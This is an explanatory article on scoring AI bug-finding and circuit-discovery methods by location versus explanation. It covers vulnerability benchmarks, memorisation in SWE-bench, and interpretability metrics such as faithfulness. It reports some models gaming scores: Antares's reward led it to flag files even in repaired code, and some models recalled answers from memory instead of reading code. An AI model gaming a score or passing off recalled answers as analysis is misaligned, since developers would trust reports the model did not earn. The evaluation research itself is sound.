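In AISLE's next experiment, fewer false alarms again came with more misses. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that has a model search a whole file for bugs and then review each finding skeptically over several rounds. He ran it with each of six models, three times on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD bug and three times on the repaired version. The scanner found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and was right about the repaired file in 17 of 18.

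Three of the models were also in the earlier test, which allows a rough comparison. Their correct reports fell from nine out of nine to six, and their false alarms from four out of nine to one. The difference between the two rates is 5/9 in both tests. A report from the scanner deserves more trust, since the models made six correct reports for every false alarm, compared with nine for every four in the earlier test. The scanner also had a harder task, because it had to search the whole file. But with nine runs on each version of a single bug, it is hard to say whether the reviews made these models better at telling the versions apart or just less willing to report.

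### Scoring each link in the explanation

The OpenBSD bug is a harder test of explanation because several things have to go wrong in sequence. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code does not check that a reported stretch starts within the data still awaiting confirmation. The sequence numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum, so a start value far outside the valid range can pass two comparisons that should never both succeed. The program may then delete the last gap in its list, follow a pointer that leads nowhere, and crash.

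Fort recorded separately whether each of his eight models identified the missing check, the wraparound and the empty pointer. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain and received an A+. Kimi K2 explained the wraparound and the empty pointer but only part of the missing check, and received an A−. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek R1 found the empty pointer but neither of its causes, and R1 explicitly dismissed the wraparound. Qwen3 32B, which had been right in five of its six FreeBSD runs, said the code was safe.

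These separate scores are more informative than the overall grades. GPT-OSS-20b, for example, received a C without identifying any of the three links. The separate scores also make it possible to account for hints in the prompt. The prompt included an instruction to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, so models that found that link were partly following instructions. The prompt did not mention the missing check, and only GPT-OSS-120b fully identified it.

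Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a similar test with a plainer prompt. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, ran five models eight times each on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD bugs. It gave them either the whole file or only the vulnerable function. Claude Opus 4.6 reported the wrong function in all eight runs when given the whole OpenBSD file, but identified at least two of the three links every time when given only the vulnerable function.

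The test also revealed two problems with scoring explanations. In one run on the OpenBSD function, DeepSeek R1 earned full marks from a keyword scorer for mentioning all three links, even though it concluded that the code was safe. On the FreeBSD function, Semgrep wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the bug, but its score table lists all eight of Gemini's answers as finding the right function with "no mechanism". Gemini had left out a detail about how the program rounds lengths, so whether it earned credit for the mechanism depended on how much detail the scorer required.

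### The right file and the wrong flaw

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models whole files in a more controlled experiment that May. They chose six bugs that Mythos had found or very probably found, including the two from AISLE's tests. Three models each attempted every bug three times, for 54 attempts in all. The models could read and search the source code but had no internet access, and the prompt left out the fix and everything published about the bug.

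The prompt gave the models some help by listing general patterns to look for, several of which fit the targets closely. One target, a bug in the video software FFmpeg, exists because a counter can reach a special value that the program uses to mean "empty". The list mentioned collisions with such values, but no model found the bug.

A model could submit at most one finding per file. The researchers compared each finding by hand with the known bug and gave credit only if it had the right location, root cause and trigger, and a plausible impact. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded. Five were by GPT-5.5, three on the FreeBSD bug and two on a memory error in FFmpeg. The model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD bug once, and Kimi K2 found nothing.

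These scores are weak evidence about current models, since newer ones have replaced all three. The label "Claude Opus 4.7" also appears to be a mistake, because the paper gives the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

In most failed attempts, the model settled early on a plausible but different flaw in the same file. On the OpenBSD task, for example, models proposed problems with urgent data or badly formed options instead of the faulty handling of gaps. A second round of model calls reviewed each finding and sometimes confirmed one that did not match the target, so David and Gervais did not use those reviews for scoring.

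At least one of the other flaws was real. Two of the six bugs are in the same FFmpeg file, and GPT-5.5 once found one while working on the other. The attempt counted as a failure, but the discovery was recorded separately.

Kimi K2's results depended heavily on the size of the location that the evaluator gave away. In AISLE's test, the model reported the FreeBSD overflow every time it was shown only the vulnerable function. David and Gervais gave it two whole files totaling 2,946 lines, and it proposed other flaws in the same authentication code in all three attempts. The size of the excerpt may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams may have used different versions of the model and AISLE's prompt also pointed out where the length came from.

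Kimi K2 submitted 21 findings across its 18 attempts, the most the rules allowed. The limit was higher than 18 because the FreeBSD task had two files. If each finding was about the file it had been given, Kimi K2 would score 18 out of 18 at the file level, but it scored zero for explaining the target flaw. Some of those findings might describe real bugs, and others might be reports a model would make about any file. David and Gervais recommend adding matched files without the known flaws to measure how often models report problems in clean code.

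## Benchmarks that score only the faulty file

Some benchmarks give a model an entire codebase and score only whether it names the faulty file. Naming the right file is a real achievement in that setting, though it would not be if the model had been given the file.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability directly with VLoc Bench, a set of 500 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 290 open-source repositories. For each one, an agent gets the code as it stood just before the fix and a general description of a type of weakness, such as path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files it should not. The prompt does not describe the particular bug. The agent can search and read the code but cannot run it, and after at most 15 commands it should submit a list of files or report that it found nothing.

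The answer key is the set of source files the developers changed to fix the vulnerability, excluding tests and documentation. The median task has three such files. In a second phase, the agent gets the same prompt with the repaired code, and the correct response is to submit no files.

### File F1

An agent could include every faulty file by submitting the whole repository, so the score also has to penalize submitting files that aren't faulty. File F1 combines precision, the share of submitted files that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty files that the agent submitted.

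Suppose the developers of a web server fixed a vulnerability by changing `auth.py` and `session.py`, and an agent submits `auth.py`, `login.py` and `routes.py`. One of its three files is correct, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the two correct files, so recall is 1/2.

File F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1/3) × (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40

The agent would have scored 0.80 if it had submitted `session.py` instead of `routes.py`, and 0.008 if it had submitted every file in a 500-file repository.

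The penalty is much weaker in a small repository. If the web server had only five source files, submitting all five would score 0.57. Models averaged 0.598 on repositories smaller than 100 kB and 0.058 on those above 10 MB. Small repositories are easier to search, but part of this difference may reflect a higher chance rate.

The best of the 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, averaged 0.229 over all 500 tasks. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model found a correct file. All 27 models were older than the GPT-6 models tested on SecPRBench.

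### The case for scoring only files

Someone has to decide which files to read before anyone can explain a bug. A short list that includes the right file saves a person or another model most of that work. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 could explain most of the OpenBSD bug once Semgrep had narrowed the search to the right function.

A specialized model can produce such lists cheaply. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three small models that much of the same Cisco team trained for this one task. The largest, Antares-3B, scored 0.223, close to GPT-5.5's score. Running all 500 tasks cost less than a dollar with Antares-3B, compared with $141 with GPT-5.5. The paper presents the model's output as candidates for a human to check.

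Scoring by script is especially useful in training, where the Antares team had to score complete searches automatically to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

The savings depend on the list containing a correct file. GPT-5.5 named at least one correct file in 36% of tasks, named only wrong files in 48%, and submitted nothing in the remaining 16%. The paths alone don't help a reader tell which lists contain a correct file.

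### Whether a correct location brings a correct explanation

If systems that find the right place nearly always explain the fault correctly, the explanation hardly needs a separate score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *KernelDiag*. Their system reads the records left by a crash of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It ranks the functions most likely to contain the fault, then explains how the top-ranked one led to the crash. They ran it on 279 real crashes and had GPT-5.2 rate each explanation from 1 to 5.

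| Rating | Top-ranked function correct (93 crashes) | Top-ranked function wrong (186 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the actual fix | 3.65 | 2.48 |
| Usefulness for making a repair | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Clarity | 4.28 | 4.18 |

Explanations of the correct function were more consistent and useful than explanations of the wrong one, but the difference in clarity was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other systems. They suggest that a language model can produce a coherent account of how a fault spread even when the account starts from the wrong function. Developers therefore cannot assume that a clear report is correct.

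Three people with experience in kernel testing also rated the explanations. When the top-ranked function was correct, their ratings averaged 4.81 for consistency and 4.97 for usefulness. This is the strongest support here for the idea that a correct location comes with a correct explanation.

But the test itself creates part of the relationship. The system has to explain the function it ranked first, so if that function is wrong, its explanation can hardly match the fix. The results also concern functions, which are much smaller than files. The system ranked the correct file first in 184 crashes but the correct function first in only 93. In at least 91 crashes, file-level scoring would give the system full credit even though it explained the wrong function.

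An explanation that identifies the right function can also leave out an important part of the cause. In an example that Wang and colleagues present as a success, a corrupted disk image crashes the kernel. According to the developers' note on the fix, the corrupted data could set a flag that made the kernel skip some checks. KernelDiag's explanation names the function that let the bad data through and traces the path to the crash, but doesn't mention the flag.

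### Programmers who saw the fault and kept looking

A bug's location is only useful if whoever receives it can work out what is wrong there. Parnin and Orso directly tested the assumption of "perfect bug understanding" in a 2011 experiment. In one task, a square block in Tetris rose when the player tried to rotate it. In the other, a program for reading XML files rejected a valid file. The debugging tool listed suspicious statements, and clicking on one opened it in the code.

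The researchers logged these clicks. In the main experiment, ten participants with usable logs clicked on the faulty statement, and only one of them stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have been checking a suspicion, but they should have finished much sooner if the fault had been obvious from the statement alone.

In a follow-up with ten other students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty statement in the list for half of them, down from 7th to 35th for Tetris and up from 83rd to 16th for the XML program. Neither change significantly affected how long the students took, although with so few students only a very large effect would have been detectable. Four students overcame the worse Tetris ranking by visiting a statement near the top of the list that was in the same function as the bug.

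An approximate location was enough to get participants started, which also counts in favour of location scoring. Most said the tool's main benefit was to point them in the right direction. Among those who completed both tasks in the main experiment, participants with the tool fixed Tetris in about nine minutes, while those without it took more than 14. Several participants without the tool changed the rotation code to hide the symptom and left the fault in place, which nobody using the tool did.

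The participants were students working on two small programs with a simple ranking tool, so the exact times are weak evidence about professional developers today. The next reader may now be a language model, which can write an explanation in seconds. But the tests on the repaired FreeBSD function showed that a model may write one even after the bug has been fixed.

### Reporting files in repaired code

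Vijay and colleagues evaluated Antares only on vulnerable repositories. Priyanshu and colleagues published its results on repaired repositories a month later, in the VLoc Bench paper. They also broke down what several models did on the vulnerable code, so readers can compare how often each model reported any files, right or wrong.

| Model | File F1 | Reported files in vulnerable code | Reported files in repaired code |
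|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two effort settings) | 0.22–0.23 | 84% | 72–81% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 98% | 97% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 99% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 71% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 73% | 67% |

Antares-3B was almost as likely to report files after the repair as before it, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the fact that it had reported something. GLM-5.2 had a lower File F1 but was much better at distinguishing faulty code from repaired code. Its advantage may be overstated, because the benchmark counts a run on repaired code as correct if the run fails without submitting anything.

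Antares's training probably explains its behaviour. Every repository in the reinforcement learning stage contained a known vulnerability, and the reward discouraged the models from declaring too early that there was none. The reward did not depend on explaining the bug. During this stage, the smallest model went from submitting 1.3 files per task to submitting 4.2. It found more of the correct files and its File F1 rose, although a smaller share of the files it submitted were correct. The 3B model instead improved by submitting fewer files with higher precision.

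A perfect score on repaired code can be just as misleading. Granite-4.0-1B, the general-purpose model from which the team trained Antares-1B, did not engage with the task, so it got every repaired repository right and scored zero on the vulnerable ones.

Some reports of vulnerabilities in repaired code may be correct, because the fix removes only one vulnerability. The repository could contain others of the same type, and the prompt specifies only the type. The judge in SecPRBench reads the explanation to check whether an agent is still reporting the repaired flaw. A scorer that sees only a file name cannot tell the repaired flaw from a different one, so the repaired version becomes a weaker test.

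### Naming the file without opening it

A system may not need to read the code to name the faulty file. In 244 of the 279 kernel crashes, the crash records already contained the name of a faulty file. The two systems that Wang and colleagues compared with KernelDiag ranked a correct file first in 57% to 59% of these crashes and in none of the other 35, so their overall scores of about 50% came entirely from crashes where the answer was in the input. KernelDiag ranked a correct file first in 71% of the 244 crashes and 31% of the other 35.

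In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of a bug report and the name of the project, and asked for the path of the faulty file. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the developers had changed in the fix.

On the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench, the models identified the faulty file 60% to 76% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. Some reports contain a file path or a line of code that reveals the location, but o3 still scored 70% on the reports without such clues.

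Liang and colleagues attribute much of this to memory. They repeated the test on 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, and every model scored lower. The best score was 53% in the paper's abstract and 56% in its chart. The comparison is imperfect because those projects are organized differently, and their files may be harder to guess. In a more direct test of memory, the models saw only the lines of code just before each part of a fix. They reproduced at least one part word for word in 12% to 32% of the problems.

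A model can also make a good guess at the faulty file without having memorized the bug. Someone who knows a library well can often tell from a complaint about a feature which file handles it. Whether the model remembered or guessed matters little when interpreting a location score, because in both cases it never examined the faulty code.

This test gives a much better chance rate than blind guessing. If a version of o3 with access to the code found a correct file for 88% of the issues, its corrected score would be (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. The correction subtracts the credit a model can earn from memory and the bug report, so the result roughly measures what it gained by reading the code.

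Another approach is to disguise the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. The success rates of four newer models on SWE-bench Verified then fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The models also took more steps, and spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the repository. The disguise did not lower the success rate on issues that arose after the models' release. These results suggest that the models had been relying on familiar names and code, partly to locate the bug.

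The prompt in VLoc Bench reveals less about the answer because it contains no bug report. But the vulnerabilities are public, and only 21 of the 500 were disclosed in 2026, so a model that recognizes a project might recall which files a past fix changed. The low scores limit how much memory can have contributed overall, but some successes could still depend on it. Tests on well-known neural circuits have a similar problem.

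### Where a file-level score is enough

File F1 is a reasonable way to choose a tool that narrows a search, as long as whoever receives the files will examine them and can reject them. The tasks should be newer than the models, or the evaluator should measure how well each model does without the code. Reporting how often a list contains nothing useful would also help, since several participants in Parnin and Orso's study gave up on the tool after too many false leads.

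A system can name the right file while explaining a different bug, so the score does not show that it understands the vulnerability or could repair it. The score also does not show whether the system can recognize safe code. Antares-1B, one of the two models that Cisco released to the public, reported files in 99% of the repositories where the vulnerability had been repaired. The command-line version of Antares has an optional setting that blocks a software update whenever the model reports a finding, so a developer who used it with Antares-1B could fix the vulnerability and still find the update blocked.

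## Circuit discovery: finding the components without saying what they compute

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it produces a behaviour. They face a version of the same scoring problem, even when the network has no fault. Here, a location is a set of components, and a mechanism is what those components do. The usual score measures how well the set reproduces the network's behaviour, so a researcher can score well without explaining what the components compute.

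### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour through the model's attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

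Part of their answer is a list of 26 heads, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it. A list like this describes a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. It shows which components are involved but not how they produce the behaviour.

The rest of their answer is the mechanism, which has three main steps:

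1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They find the earlier "John" and pass on its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They use that signal to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The other heads help with these steps, act as backups, or push against the right answer.

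A researcher could identify the same 26 heads but wrongly think that they repeat whichever name came first. That rule would also produce "Mary" in the example, but it would fail on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the first name is the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested what the heads do. They calculated what a name-mover head would output if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was under 20%.

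They also tested what the first-step heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the other sentence had the names in different positions, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. When it had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence that the signal is mostly about position.

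If this account is right and the model finds the correct name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages in which a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes just before John gives something away, so that both names appear twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, but a list of heads alone would have given no reason to try them.

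### Patching and ablation

To find the heads in the first place, researchers change a component's output and watch what happens to the model's answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the basic technique, activation patching, as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researchers record every component's output.
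2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a version without the relevant information, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of these sentences again, but the researchers substitute one component's output from the other run. Everything after that component then proceeds as usual.

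GPT-2 small assigns each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. On average, the right name's logit is 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

If replacing head 9.9's output in a clean run with its output from a corrupted run shrinks the gap, the model was using that head to choose the name. Substituting the clean output into a corrupted run tests whether the head is enough to restore the preference.

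Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. This let them work backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the final scores and then the heads that influence those.

To test a whole circuit, researchers *ablate* everything outside it, which means replacing the outputs of those components with uninformative ones, such as zeros, an average over many prompts, or the outputs from another prompt. Zeros are the crudest choice, because later components may depend on receiving a typical value. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name repeats.

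Ablation can also hide a component's importance. Ablating all the name-mover heads at once reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

### Calculating faithfulness

The *faithfulness* of a circuit measures how closely it reproduces the whole model's output when everything outside it is ablated. A common formula is:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

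Here *m* is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has a gap of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the model. Suppose the empty circuit still favours the right name by 0.50. Then:

f = (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 0.85

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means it matches the model. The score can also exceed 1, which means the circuit does better at the task than GPT-2 small and so describes it less accurately. For example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the model's preference for the right name, so a circuit that leaves them out might have a gap of 4.50 and a faithfulness of 1.31.

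The formula doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the heads, so the researcher who thinks they repeat the first name would get the same 0.85 as Wang and colleagues.

A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing parts. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup heads and no heads that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. The simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness, because its gap was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But when the researchers removed whole groups of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model often performed much better than the simpler circuit.

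The full circuit also had limits. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, which is almost as large as the original preference.

### The two circuit scores in MIB

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Many researchers now use automatic methods, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them. Its tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

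In the circuit track described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), entrants mark each component or connection with either a yes or no, or a number for its importance, and the format has no place for an explanation.

The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, so that a method cannot score well just by choosing a convenient size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share *k* of the connections, the two scores are:

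Circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

Circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 at sizes up to half the model's and 1.2 at larger sizes. Its CPR is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.90, and its CMD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. A method with a constant faithfulness of 0.9 would have the same CPR but a CMD of only 0.10, because its faithfulness stays closer to 1.

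CPR is useful for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for finding all components that affect it, including those that hurt performance. The two measures differ greatly in practice. The best CPR that Arad and colleagues report for IOI in GPT-2 small is 2.43, so the circuits with that score favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. On CMD, where 0 is perfect, several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

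Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit so they could check locations directly. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's real connections above the others, where guessing would be expected to score 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, scored 0.28. They ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, its nearly perfect faithfulness in one model did not guarantee that it would find the right connections in another.

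### Locating a causal variable

A circuit can show which pathways matter without showing what information they carry. MIB therefore has a separate track for locating causal variables, in which entrants must find where a model represents a particular concept.

Mueller and colleagues supply the hypothesis as a small program. For two-digit addition, the program has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Entrants submit where in the network they think this variable is, and a function that converts the network's activity there into separate features.

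The benchmark tests the claim by swapping features between two runs. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the program carries a one, while for 30 + 47 it carries nothing. If the chosen features hold the carry and nothing else, moving them from the second run into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The tested methods mostly failed to find the carry. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and in the best layer of Llama-3.1, at most 65% of swaps had the predicted effect. These models may not add by carrying at all. The methods did better on multiple-choice questions, where every swap of a variable representing the right answer's position had the predicted effect in the best layer of Qwen-2.5.

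This track tests a mechanism more directly than faithfulness does, because a false hypothesis should lead to wrong predictions. But the benchmark supplies the hypothesis, and entrants only have to locate the concept it describes. This is the reverse of AISLE's experiment with the FreeBSD bug, in which models were given the location and had to find the flaw.

The hypothesis may also explain very little. The program for multiple-choice questions has a variable for the position of the right answer, but it looks that position up in a table. An entrant could earn a perfect score without anyone knowing how the model works out which answer is right.

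How strict the test is depends on which functions entrants may use to translate the network's activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without limits on these functions, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, so even a perfect match would be worthless as evidence.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this choice some support, since it reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing such a variable non-linearly. But Arad and colleagues report that entrants later improved their scores partly by using non-linear translations. The scores alone don't show whether those entrants found variables that linear methods miss or benefited from the extra flexibility.

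One safeguard is to repeat the search with scrambled labels. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then asked them to explain their answers. In one model, a pattern of activity predicted very accurately which option the note named, and altering that pattern shifted the words the model was likely to use in its explanation. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the shift had little to do with which option the note named.

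### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain. A head inside the circuit may normally receive signals from heads outside it, but during the test it receives replacement values. A circuit might therefore score well because it happens to tolerate those values.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with circuits of equal size. They started with published circuits for IOI and three other tasks, and the known circuits of ten artificial models. They then replaced parts of each circuit with the same number of parts from outside it, swapping anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit.

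They compared each pair of circuits on two measures. The first was faithfulness, calculated from how closely the circuit's full set of output probabilities matched the model's. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts or, for one task, a correct answer. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

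When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the altered pairs on the four published tasks. The rates were higher for circuits found by automatic methods. Among these methods, EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate each connection's importance, ACDC removes connections whose replacement has little effect, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

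| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss on new prompts in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The average losses are small. Geng and colleagues used 100 new prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some misrankings may therefore be sampling noise. Others may occur because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall but match its top answer less often. Replacing signals with zeros caused much larger errors, raising the average loss for misranked Edge-SP pairs to 11.75 points.

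To test whether the replacement signals caused the misrankings, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They kept the circuits unchanged but restored some of the intact model's signals around them. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring the signals entering about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

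This is strong evidence that the rankings depend on the replacement signals. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes a ranking more accurate, because the search could try up to 50 combinations per pair, and a restored signal can contain information that the circuit could not compute itself. Running the same search on pairs that were already ranked correctly would show how easily it overturns a correct ranking.

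The better measure in this experiment is also behavioural. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. This could happen with their own IOI prompts, which all use a template that names the indirect object first. A circuit that only repeated the first name in the prompt would agree with GPT-2 small almost every time.

### Different circuits for one computation

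An evaluator could instead score a circuit by its overlap with a published one, but two circuits can have quite different connections and still perform the same computation.

Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task. A model is given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and must produce the target. They made four versions of the task, each using words of a different frequency, and a fifth that mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each version in five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

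In the largest model, two circuits for different word frequencies shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits for the same frequency shared 38%. The low overlap therefore didn't show that circuits specialized in rare or common words, as it had first seemed to. Connections that ACDC had selected for just one version of the task improved performance on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

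The researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests did detect a difference in those networks. The tests could still have missed specialization inside a component or at particular word positions. For this task, though, the differences between circuits look mostly like noise from the search.

An answer key with only one of these circuits would penalize the others, much as a bug benchmark can penalize a system for citing a line the developers did not change. But a looser rule gives too much credit. When Makou and colleagues counted every outgoing connection of a selected component as part of the circuit, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

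Circuits with different components can also differ in what they do. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and what the circuits did showed almost no agreement beyond chance. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones.

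Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits varied greatly in size. Even between circuits of the same size, Mahale found a 27% chance of disagreement about whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most. The chance was 38% for random circuits, so the methods had found something real, but not enough to establish which layers mattered most. Makou and colleagues changed only the words and the random draw, while Mahale also changed the discovery method and its settings. This probably explains much of the difference between their results.

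A task may not have a single circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small used different circuits to match verbs to their subjects in differently worded sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

The explanation can remain uncertain even when the location is known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and ruling out the case where both are, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where only one is.

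The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fitted their activity. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network by swapping internal values. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

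A toy network may allow far more valid explanations than a language model. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, although larger networks had more. But the experiment shows that a perfect score for a circuit, or even for a causal variable, does not always identify a single mechanism.

### What a faithful circuit is good for

Defenders of circuit discovery can reply that finding a faithful circuit is a necessary first step, since it is hard to explain what a component does before finding it. Wang and colleagues narrowed 144 heads to 26, which made it practical to test the important ones individually. Automatic methods also find more than chance would. Each of the 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any one of the 75 reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

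"Necessary" is a little too strong, because researchers can also start with an algorithm and search for it, as Méloux and colleagues did. But the reply is right that a faithful circuit narrows the possible explanations. If the circuit reproduces the behaviour well, an explanation that depends on a head outside it needs further support, such as evidence that the head is a backup.

How much more researchers need to show about a circuit depends on what they want from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contrasts a realist view, that a network runs a particular algorithm, with a pragmatic view that judges explanations by their usefulness. Researchers who want to suppress a behaviour may only need a set of components whose removal reliably suppresses it, but they have to rule out the alternatives if they claim to know the model's algorithm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability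 Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists finding *a* circuit and announcing it as *the* circuit as a common way that claims go beyond the evidence.

Causal scrubbing is one way to test the explanation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers replace activity inside the model with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if the duplicate-token heads pass on only a position, their outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions should work just as well. Wang and colleagues' test of these heads followed similar logic. Someone still has to propose the hypothesis, and researchers have begun to give that job to AI agents. IOI is a poor test of these agents because GPT-5 can already describe the circuit when asked, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability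 Agents* (2026) shows.

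## Interpretability agents that explain a circuit they were given

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, describes an evaluation that gives no credit for locating a circuit. The researchers tell an AI agent which components make up the circuit, and the agent has to explain what each one does. The agent can still get undeserved credit, because it can guess or remember an explanation as easily as a location.

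### Six circuits and a judge

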